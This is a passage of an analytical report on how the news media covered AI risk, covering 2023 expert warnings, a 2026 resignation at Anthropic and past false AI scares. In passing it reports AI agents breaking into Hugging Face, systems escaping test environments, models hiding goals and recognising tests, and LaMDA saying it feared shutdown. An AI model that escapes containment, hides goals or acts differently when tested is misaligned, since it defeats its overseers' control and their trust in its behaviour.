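Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets also meant different things by AI safety. Left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that work badly, such as chatbots with guardrails that users can easily break. Right-leaning outlets focused on systems that might become dangerously capable and cause mass harm or extinction, which fits their slightly higher figure in the 27-country study. However, the evidence for this difference is a set of examples rather than a count, and right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8% of the American articles, or roughly 460.

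### Before and after ChatGPT

News coverage of AI rose sharply after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles published in the six months before the release and the six months after. They came from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it.

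They then used software to label the "semantic frames" in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, along with the roles people and things play in it. It is a narrower idea than the framing of a whole news story. The word "warning" evokes a frame with a speaker and a topic. In one example, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the speaker is "artists" and the topic is the use of such images.

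The study's best-known result is that the share of frames that were warnings roughly tripled after ChatGPT's release. This is easy to misread, because warnings were a small part of the language to begin with and, as the example about artists shows, a "warning" may have nothing to do with extinction. Danger-related frames together rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of the total, and the share of articles containing at least one rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

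Two people each read 400 sentences that contained danger-related language, half from before the release and half from after, to learn what the danger was. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. In the rest, AI was neutral or helped prevent harm. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but vague references to threats from AI also roughly doubled, to 28% by one reader's count and 30.5% by the other's.

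The direction of the change is convincing, but its size is less certain. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, and coverage on the Indian sites grew about tenfold, so the mix of outlets differed between the periods being compared. The later articles also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), which gave them more chances to include a danger-related word.

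*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study, analyzed 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States over the same twelve months. It found a similar overall shift after ChatGPT's release, with negative sentiment rising 59% and positive sentiment falling 26%. The study also measured "AI anxiety" with an index of features such as uncertainty, clickbait and wording that treats AI as an independent agent. The index rose 61% in regional newspapers and fell 7% in national ones. The features in the index are only weakly correlated, so its exact percentages may not be reliable. Still, the results suggest that national newspapers could publish more negative headlines about AI while describing the technology more soberly.

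Over a longer period the change looks modest. For a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) used word-counting software to analyze 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, at about the same rate in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Yet language about the future became more positive, especially in centrist outlets. Paluch had predicted a jump in both measures around the release of ChatGPT, but in the full sample neither changed reliably from the month before to the month after. One possible reason is that the search required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence" and may have missed stories that referred only to ChatGPT.

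### Who gets to speak

Counts of topics don't show whose view of AI readers get. Nielsen's institute studied British coverage in 2018 and linked nearly 60% of articles to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) provides more recent figures. It covers one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sample runs from November 2020 to 17 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Eleven coders read 1,588 articles and recorded each interpretation of AI and who offered it. Separately, the researchers used software to do a similar analysis.

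| Speaker | Share by hand coding | Share by software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The two methods give such different results because they count different things. The software counted named people and organizations that were the subject of a sentence, so it treated a politician who merely did something as a voice in the debate. It also missed most journalists, who rarely name themselves in their own articles. Hand coding is clearly better for identifying who speaks. In the hand-coded results, journalists do most of the interpreting. Among the other voices, business accounts for about 36% and scientists for about 31%.

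The results also differed on tone. Progress was the most common theme under both methods, but the human coders found mostly favorable views of it, while the software found mostly unfavorable ones. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software's insensitivity to context. For instance, an article about AI that detects tumors may contain many negative words even though the news is good. This matters for the dispute over alarmism because many of the largest studies rely on software to judge tone.

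In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* and found that an article's tone was related to its choice of sources. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake or nobody at all. Articles that quoted politicians or former tech employees were mostly critical, and so were seven of the eight that quoted activists.

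Company sources may partly explain why some coverage is more favorable, but the topic could determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a new product will call the company, while one covering a dispute over surveillance will call an activist. Reporters can also supply criticism themselves when their sources don't. In the *New York Times*, 38% of the articles that quoted only interested parties still put more weight on AI's drawbacks than on its benefits, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

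It is harder to establish who talks about extinction in particular. In the sample that ended just before ChatGPT, Zai and colleagues found that campaigners, citizens and non-scientific experts were relatively likely to take an apocalyptic view, while business and political voices were the most euphoric. In *Reframing Datafication*, Paganoni and Becerra (2026) studied 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language articles that run to July 2024, and found that major technology leaders often shaped the story that AI might wipe out humanity. The sources may have changed after ChatGPT, when company heads began to give such warnings publicly. But Paganoni and Becerra based their conclusion on a close reading of selected articles and did not count speakers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

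### Hype, disappointment and inevitability

Vicsek and colleagues mainly examined whether newspapers exaggerate what AI can do. The articles they studied date from July 2021 to June 2022, a quiet period before ChatGPT. Of these articles, 46% gave more weight to AI's benefits and 37% to its costs. The *Wall Street Journal* was the most favorable of the three newspapers, and half of the *Washington Post*'s articles stressed costs.

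Very few articles made grandiose claims for AI, and those that did usually confined them to a sentence or two linked to someone from the industry. Disappointment was more common, as when the *New York Times* called IBM's Watson system a "sobering example" of technological hype. The most frequent complaint, made in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

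Most AI stories in these three newspapers that year were about ordinary products with ordinary faults. This is some evidence against the complaint academics made to Chubb and her colleagues in 2020, that stories present AI as either a threat or a miracle cure.

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, they found a recurring attitude they call "open-ended technological inevitability", the view that AI will transform society whatever anyone does, but that nobody knows whether the result will be good or bad. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change.

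Magalhães argues that journalists ended up serving the interests of the big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. The second claim is a judgement about what newspapers ought to do, which the study can't prove. But the idea of inevitability explains how one article can both alarm readers and promote the technology. An article saying that AI is coming and could be as important as the atomic bomb may frighten readers and also make investors want to own part of it.

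### Alarmist or promotional?

For most of the period that scholars have studied, news coverage of AI was largely promotional. Nielsen cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, by Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman, covers 3,098 articles published over 11 years in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. According to a summary by Vicsek and colleagues, it found that coverage before ChatGPT dealt more with expected benefits than with risks, although it had grown more critical since 2010. A few reporters strongly influenced this coverage, with Cade Metz of the *New York Times* alone writing more than 200 of the articles.

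Studies disagree even on how the tone of early coverage changed. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) cites one study in which American coverage became more negative between 2009 and 2018, and another in which British and American coverage became more positive between 1980 and 2020. Both could be right if coverage became more positive over several decades and then somewhat more negative in the 2010s.

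Evidence of alarm in news coverage mostly comes from after November 2022. Roe and Perkins studied 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found them "oscillating" between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. Their sample covers only five months of unusually intense interest, and headlines tend to be more dramatic than their articles.

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

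| Study | Outlets | Period | What the researchers counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 3 American dailies | 2021–2022 | Whole articles, by hand | Benefits somewhat ahead of costs |
| Zai and colleagues | 8 newspapers, 4 countries | 2020–2022 | Interpretations, by hand and software | Progress the leading theme |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news sites | 2022–2023 | Types of wording in sentences | More language about danger |
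| *An Alien in the Newsroom* | 10 newspapers, 5 countries | 2022–2023 | Headlines | More negative after ChatGPT |
| Allaham and colleagues | 168 outlets, 27 countries | 2022–2024 | Harms in articles | Existential risk in 7.2% of articles about harms |

The samples' dates explain some of the disagreement. The first two samples end before ChatGPT and the next two cover its arrival, so coverage could have been fairly favorable and then become more worried. But the samples also cover different outlets. Ryazanov and colleagues left out newspapers that require a subscription, which are the ones Vicsek and colleagues studied, so we can't be sure how much of the difference comes from the date and how much from the type of newspaper. The headline study suggests that both matter, since its anxiety index rose in regional newspapers and fell in national ones.

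The amount of coverage can also make the news seem more alarmist than the percentages suggest. Across the 18 sites in the study of free news sites, the share of articles with danger-related language rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% after it. But total coverage grew from 132 articles a month to 842, so the number with such language rose more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month to about 377. Articles without danger-related language also increased, from about 82 a month to 465, and were still the majority. A technologist who remembers many frightening articles from early 2023 and a critic who remembers a lot of product news are probably both right.

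Most of the harms in the 27-country study were job losses, political deception, privacy violations, discrimination and the like, so an article can be negative about AI without suggesting that humanity will go extinct. The complaint about killer robots therefore doesn't describe the typical article about AI well, even after ChatGPT. The complaint that newspapers repeat company claims fits product news better than it fits the critical reporting in the *Washington Post*.

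### What the samples leave out

Every sample described so far ends before 2025. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) used a database of more than 1,600 English-language news outlets to measure coverage from January 2025 to June 2026. About 10% of all stories mentioned AI, compared with about 2% for climate change. But the search didn't sort stories by kind of risk, so its results can't be used to tell whether existential risk has become a bigger part of AI news since 2024. The data also end before September 2026, when, as Axios reported, the extinction debate reached millions of people who had not known about it.

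The counts are even less informative about fringe claims. Few content analyses code them, and none of those described here reports how many articles repeated a false story about AI or a conspiracy theory. The 27-country study excluded outlets that its rating service classed as conspiracy-pseudoscience, questionable or satirical. That was reasonable for comparing political leanings, but it removed the outlets most likely to carry fringe claims. In the six-country study, conspiracy theories appear as something AI might help to spread, not as claims about AI itself.

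Coding fringe claims would also take more work than coding topics. A coder can tell whether an article is about extinction just by reading it, but has to check outside evidence to decide whether its anecdote about a rogue machine is false. The coder must also record whether the journalist endorses the claim, attributes it to someone or debunks it, because a simple search for the claim wouldn't distinguish between the three.

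## Two waves of expert warnings in the news, 2023 and 2026

To follow a single warning from its source to the headline, we have to read the coverage of particular events, not just count articles. The warnings of spring 2023 made extinction a regular news topic, and a resignation in September 2026 drew a far larger audience. Both cases are famous because they were unusual, so they can show how reporters lose a detail or pick a misleading label, but not how often this happens in ordinary AI stories.

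### Spring 2023: two letters and a resignation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed it. The *New York Times* and Reuters both named Musk in their headlines and included a phrase from the letter about risks to society. Someone who read only those headlines would not have learned that two of the field's best-known scientists also wanted a pause.

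The list of signatures was unreliable at first. It included false names, such as China's president, Xi Jinping. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to deny having signed. Reuters also contacted researchers whose work the letter cited, and some of them objected to the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who later criticized the AI Impacts survey, said the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. Contacting these researchers was useful because readers may assume that people cited in a letter agree with it.

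On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, "the Godfather of A.I.", had left Google and was warning of danger ahead. His immediate worries were false images and lost jobs, and he also saw a threat to humanity further off. The same day, he complained on Twitter that the article implied he had left to criticize Google. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. Reporters easily make this mistake because a resignation looks like an accusation against the employer.

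The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. More than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the signatories kept it to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

The statement called for making the risk a global priority but gave no probability or date. The BBC's headline, that AI "could lead to extinction, experts warn", turned this request into a cautious forecast. The *New York Times* attributed the warning to "industry leaders". Both labels fit some of the signatories, but "experts" encourages readers to trust the warning, while "industry leaders" makes them wonder what the signatories have to gain.

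The BBC also quoted scientists who disagreed, including Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who thought current AI was nowhere near capable enough for such disasters and that talk of them distracted from present harms. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?*, a newsletter column, that he respected Bengio and Hinton but could not see how AI posed a serious risk of extinction. An academic writing for The Conversation suspected groupthink, to which scientists are as prone as anyone. He had published papers on ChatGPT's predecessors in 2020 and 2021, when few people outside the field were paying attention, and thought the main change since then was that the public could now use the technology.

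Schneier on Security (2023), the blog of security expert Bruce Schneier, later said that the rival camps usually promoted their own views without acknowledging that others existed. If so, a reporter who interviews one person from each camp gets two self-contained accounts of AI and little help comparing them.

### September 2026: how the story broke

By the time Jacob Coxon resigned, reporters could write about incidents as well as forecasts. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Systems from Anthropic and Meta had also escaped their test environments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Also in July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition asking for a way to slow development. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared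 for the consequences if AI kept improving so quickly.

Two days later, on a Tuesday evening, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive report on Coxon's departure. The Greek newspaper *To Vima* also carried the report. Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He told the *Journal* that he found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest but no longer believed any company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks, unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

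Soon afterwards, Coxon posted several messages on X. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that could improve itself. He also wrote that AI's developers sincerely believe it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The sequence suggests that he planned the announcement, but that does not mean he was being dishonest.

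Colleagues then joined in, which had rarely happened after earlier resignations. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI pursue its developers' intended goals. He replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

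These replies were good evidence for Coxon's claim about what developers believe. But Hubinger and Marks are safety specialists at a company that has always stressed safety, and Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". So "the people building AI" was too broad a description of those who shared the fear. The Associated Press (AP) changed it to the more accurate "some working on AI development".

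### A hundred million views

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared the response with the responses to two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within a day, and paddo put the figure at 169 million by 13 September.

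The AP wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. But X counts views, so someone who scrolls past a post four times can add four to the total. Lichtenberg stretched the figure further by including "over 100 million accounts on X" among those showing that extinction had become an acceptable political topic. People can see a post without agreeing with it, and some share posts to mock or argue with them.

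Lichtenberg was more careful elsewhere in the article. He described an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. He therefore concluded that the size of Coxon's audience did not make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

### Researcher, whistleblower or doomsayer

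The AP called Coxon a researcher, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline called him a worker. Axios called him a "whistleblower" in the headline of its interview (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). The Information called him a "doomsayer" in *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, and Gizmodo called him a "doomlord" in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

A whistleblower reveals wrongdoing they know about from the inside, and Axios's own interview shows that this was the wrong word for Coxon. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners in future. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, who pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company.

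The whistleblower label spread anyway. It appeared in the titles of *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website, and *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026), which was published in India and drew on the Axios interview. In the Daily Wire, Berrien's *AI Insiders Reveal The Nightmare Scenario Keeping Them Up At Night* described researchers at both companies as "publicly blowing the whistle". Coxon had offered a forecast and his reasons for it, but readers of these stories could reasonably have expected leaked documents or an allegation that someone could investigate.

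"Doomsayer" is unfair in a different way, because it suggests someone who habitually predicts disaster, and readers see the word before the argument. Coxon objected to the similar word "doomer", telling *Time* that the heads of the AI companies say much the same things in public. He was right about that, although their agreement doesn't make the forecast true.

"Researcher" is the best of these words because it only describes his job. But it leaves out that Coxon specialized in making AI more capable, not safer, which a reader might want to know. This made his departure more striking, since he was giving up the work he warned about. It also meant Hubinger's assessment of the safety research deserved more weight than his.

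### How long Coxon worked at Anthropic

Coxon wrote that he had spent the last three years doing research at both companies. The AP repeated this accurately, though a hurried reader might think he had spent three years at each. Fortune published a longer version of the AP's report as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Its headline referred to "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", as if he had worked at only one company.

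Coxon told Mills he had been at Anthropic for four months, but TechSpot (2026) reported that he moved there in July 2026, which would make it about two. The four-month figure is more credible because it came from Coxon and fits the vesting schedule. Shares vest after six months, and he said he left two months before his would have vested.

This matters because four months may be enough to learn how colleagues talk about risk, but not to watch a company's behavior change over several years. The Fortune headline therefore made Coxon seem a much better witness to Anthropic's conduct than he was. But he had spent most of the three years at OpenAI, so critics who mention only the four months make him seem newer to the industry than he was.

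Forlini wrote that Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, which protected him from the criticism that he could make millions from the company's planned stock market listing. That is fair about Anthropic, but Mills reported that Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own listing. If frightening claims about AI raise the value of AI companies, as some critics think, he could still gain from them. There is no sign that this motivated him, but a report that says he gave up his Anthropic shares should also mention his OpenAI shares.

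Some discrepancies were less important. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dated the posts to Monday instead of Tuesday. She also reported more than 1,300 signatures on the July petition, while the *Inquirer* reported more than 1,100, perhaps because people were still signing. The AP reported that Senator Bernie Sanders would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, but according to the *Journal* he had introduced one the week before. A reporter could have settled that by checking congressional records.

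### From "could" to a date

Within about a day, the Anthropic researchers had made four different statements about the future.

| Speaker | What could happen | When | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, to the *Journal* | Things are "out of control" | By the end of 2027 | None |
| Coxon, on X, about developers' beliefs | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Over 10% |
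| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | In the next few years | None |

The end of the decade was about four years away, while Hubinger's period ran until 2036, and journalists often confused the two. In Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, the first half of the quotation came from Coxon and the time limit from Hubinger. Paddo's summary gave Hubinger's 10% as his estimate for "this decade". This made Hubinger sound much more pessimistic, because a 10% risk over four years means a higher risk per year than 10% over ten.

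Forlini's headline attributed to Coxon the claim that AI "could kill us all by 2030", but he had said that AI's developers believe this. He probably believes it too, but the two claims need different evidence. A reporter can ask developers what they believe, but nobody can check today whether AI will kill everyone by 2030.

None of these reports changed "could" to "will". Headlines that kept the date but dropped the odds came closest to stating a deadline. Cove's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade*, for example, left out Hubinger's figure. The AP understated the warning, writing that AI "could threaten human life" by the end of the decade. Many ordinary technologies threaten human life, so its readers would not have realized that Coxon was talking about the death of everyone.

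Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about a superintelligence that might come from AI improving itself. TechSpot included this, but Nolan and the Inquirer quoted the 10% figure without it. It was probably the most useful context they could have given anxious readers, who might have wondered whether chatbots were still safe to use. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) similarly explained in its own words that nobody was warning of an imminent threat.

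Unlike most other reporters, Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with a survey, the 2022 AI Impacts survey, and called its 10% median for loss of control close to his figure. But that question had no time limit and included futures in which people survive, while Hubinger had given at least the same probability to a worse outcome within ten years. He was considerably more worried than the typical respondent, so the comparison gave readers the wrong idea about how common his view was.

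### Did the press announce conscious machines?

The technology journalist Karl Bode wrote the harshest review of the coverage. His *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) accused the press of telling the public that software "had gained human-level awareness" and was about to kill everyone on the planet. He called this a work of fiction that journalists and the tech industry had collaborated on.

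The news reports don't support the first part of the charge. The AP wrote about systems that might elude human control, and the Inquirer about models that "could become too powerful for humans to control". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) described self-improving AI as hypothetical. None of them reported that software was conscious, and the warnings don't depend on its being conscious. A chess program can beat its owner without being aware of anything, and a more powerful system could likewise do harm without awareness.

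Some wording came closer to what Bode described. The *Journal* wrote that AI systems can "adopt nefarious goals" and try to hide them from people. Coxon told Mills that models "know when they're being tested" and think about it. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that the technology "has the capacity to engineer a doomsday", as if it could already do so. Verbs like "know" and "adopt" are shorthand for what a system does, but readers may well picture a mind with feelings and plans. A careful reporter could write that a model's output shows it has recognized a test, which is clumsier but describes something others can check.

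Bode's example doesn't show what he says it does. He objected to the *New York Times* telling listeners that Coxon was engaged in a whistleblower's "rebellion" that would "change everything". That is a reasonable complaint about hero worship, but it has nothing to do with awareness. Bode also wrote that Coxon's main concern was that software had already become sentient and escaped, but Coxon had written that superhuman systems would arrive "soon". Part of the escape story was true, since AI systems had broken out of their test environments that summer.

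Bode's criticism of the evidence was better founded. Coxon offered no documents, and Bode was right that four months is a short time to get to know a company. His stronger complaint, that reporters let a dramatic forecast crowd out coverage of the harm AI companies do now, is a judgement about priorities and would stand even if every sentence in the coverage had been accurate. He weakened it by attaching it to a claim that anyone can disprove by reading the reports.

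### Second thoughts

Journalists began questioning the coverage almost at once. In a note to readers, Axios admitted that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that members of Congress needed to know about them. Its reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. The reporters thought it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. This is a good reason to report what insiders believe, but readers then have to trust people whose evidence they can't see.

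On 10 September Fortune published three quite different articles about Coxon's warning. The first, just before 9 a.m., was the AP report with the headline about what Coxon "saw". In the early afternoon, Lichtenberg asked why this warning had spread when better-known people had been saying the same thing for years. Shortly before 4:30 p.m., Forlini complained that Coxon had given no proof or specific examples of anything he had seen. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy.

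Forlini was right about the lack of specifics, but wrong that Coxon had suggested nothing for the public or governments to do. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’*, published with the first news of his resignation, quotes him as writing that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

The same Gizmodo story was one of the few to dispute a specific claim. Coxon had written that no other human activity was as dangerous as building AI, and Gizmodo pointed to greenhouse gas emissions and an ongoing war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal. Readers can weigh that comparison without knowing anything about machine learning.

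The public radio programme *On the Media* covered the subject on 18 September in WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. The host, Brooke Gladstone, interviewed Joshua Rothman of the *New Yorker* about two competing stories, one that exaggerates AI's power and one that plays it down. They discussed how both sides risk misunderstanding the technology and what to do about it. This was a better approach than asking whether Coxon was a hero or a crank, because someone can dislike the hype and still think the danger is real.

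Rothman had also taken part in *Geoffrey Hinton*, a WNYC Studios radio feature from the earlier wave, in which Hinton explained how artificial neural networks learn. A long interview has room for such explanations, and listeners who roughly understand how a system works can better judge a warning about it. But the *On the Media* episode came ten days after Coxon's posts, and most of the posts' huge audience had seen them in the first two days.

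### Whom reporters asked

The two waves differed mainly in who answered the warnings. In 2023 reporters could find well-known scientists on both sides, and the BBC's story on the extinction statement quoted some who thought the fear was misplaced. In the first days after Coxon's resignation, the *Journal*, the AP, Nolan, the Inquirer and Axios quoted colleagues who agreed with him and politicians who wanted action, but no named scientist who disputed the risk. Any critics who appeared were mostly unnamed people who suspected a marketing campaign.

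Such scientists were available. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, responded with two essays on his own website. The first, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was furious, and its title turned a warning into a threat. In the second, calmer essay, Newport made the technical objection that nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI has any idea how to build a superintelligence. He and Hubinger disagree about something important, and experts could have argued about it in the news reports, but readers got an argument about whether Coxon was sincere instead.

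The July break-ins may be part of the reason. In 2023 a skeptic could reply that AI was nowhere near capable of anything so dangerous. By September 2026 AI agents had attacked a real company without anyone asking them to, and reporters may have felt less need to quote someone calling the worry far-fetched. The incidents did make loss of control more plausible, but breaking into a computer network is still far from killing everyone. An independent scientist could have explained how much the break-ins revealed about that larger risk.

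The 2026 coverage also presented old warnings as new. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) opened with the claim that researchers had shaken the world by publicly acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. But hundreds of researchers had publicly called extinction a risk three years earlier, and many had estimated its probability. Another Axios article that week pointed out that influential people in AI had held views like Hubinger's for years. The new developments in 2026 were that current employees had publicly backed a colleague who had just resigned, and that people outside the field were listening.

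Both waves show the value of going back to the person who gave the warning. Hinton corrected the reason given for his departure on the day the article appeared. Mills interviewed Coxon the day after his posts and learned how long he had worked at Anthropic, which shares he still owned, and that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals. Any reporter who reached him could have asked the same questions, though the AP tried and got no reply. Editors also need to use the answers, because Mills's article contained the best evidence that Coxon was not a whistleblower, yet Axios still called him one in the headline.

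## False and fringe AI stories that reached the news

Coxon warned about the future, but several of the best-known AI scares of the past decade were about events that had supposedly already happened. Reporters could have checked most of these stories before publishing, sometimes with a single phone call.

### Facebook's chatbots

In the summer of 2017, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down its chatbots after they invented their own language. The outlets were right about the language. Researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech had trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. Kahn (2026) explains in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that nothing in the training required the programs to stick to English, so they drifted into a shorthand. A chatbot would write something like "i i can i i i everything else" to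 propose taking three items and leaving the rest to the other.

The outlets were wrong about why the researchers intervened. The team wanted chatbots that could bargain with people, and people wouldn't understand the chatbots' shorthand, so they changed the settings and continued the research. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson said that the private language "wasn't what they set out to investigate".

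The story spread partly because outlets relied on each other. TheBlaze's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they begin speaking their own language* (2017) credited the *Independent*. Its headline implied that the new language had frightened someone into shutting the robots down, but a photo caption gave the real reason. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* reported that "things got out of hand". It opened with Elon Musk's recent remark that Mark Zuckerberg had a limited understanding of AI, which made the shutdown look like proof that Musk was right.

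By 1 August, a day after the excitement peaked, The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) told journalists to calm down. It had plenty of examples of overexcited coverage, including an Australian television channel that had announced an "artificial intelligence emergency". The researchers had published a paper explaining the experiment, so a reporter could have caught the mistake without phoning Facebook. The study also offered a better story, which was that people who negotiated with the chatbots couldn't tell they were dealing with machines.

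### Google's LaMDA

Blake Lemoine's job at Google was to find out whether its chatbot LaMDA showed prejudice, for instance against certain religions, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). His conversations with LaMDA persuaded him that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. The *Washington Post* broke the story in June 2022.

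The Google engineer's evidence that LaMDA was sentient was nine transcribed conversations, as *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports. In one of them, the chatbot called itself a person and said it feared being turned off. Mind Matters' *When LaMDA “Talked” to a Google Engineer, Turns Out It Had Help* (2022) pointed to signs that someone had edited the published conversation and called for the raw transcript. The raw transcript would have been worth seeing, but it could not have settled whether LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA had learned to predict the next words from vast amounts of internet text, as ABC7 News' *No, Google's AI is not sentient* explained. The people who wrote that text mostly describe themselves as people and have fears, so a program imitating them would produce the same sentences whether or not it felt anything.

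A more useful check would have been to ask LaMDA to explain why it had no feelings. If it did so just as fluently, neither answer would be much evidence about whether it had feelings.

Nobody denied that Lemoine's conversations with the chatbot took place, so outlets could not correct this story by establishing what had happened. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) at least attributed the claim to the engineer in its headline. ABC7's flat "not sentient" is probably true, but there is no agreed test for sentience, and Google, whose review rejected the claim, was hardly a neutral judge. Opinion outside the company was better evidence, and *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022) reported that if AI researchers could agree on anything, it was that Lemoine was wrong. His claim was therefore fringe, even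 though it came from inside Google.

Google put Lemoine on leave for breaching confidentiality, including by hiring a lawyer to defend the rights of its chatbot LaMDA. Lemoine replied that he had only introduced them and that LaMDA had hired the lawyer. The headline of Lodewick's *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (2022) presented this as a correction. But a chatbot can't hire anyone unless a person passes on the messages, so a reporter should have asked the lawyer who the client was.

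### The drone that killed its operator

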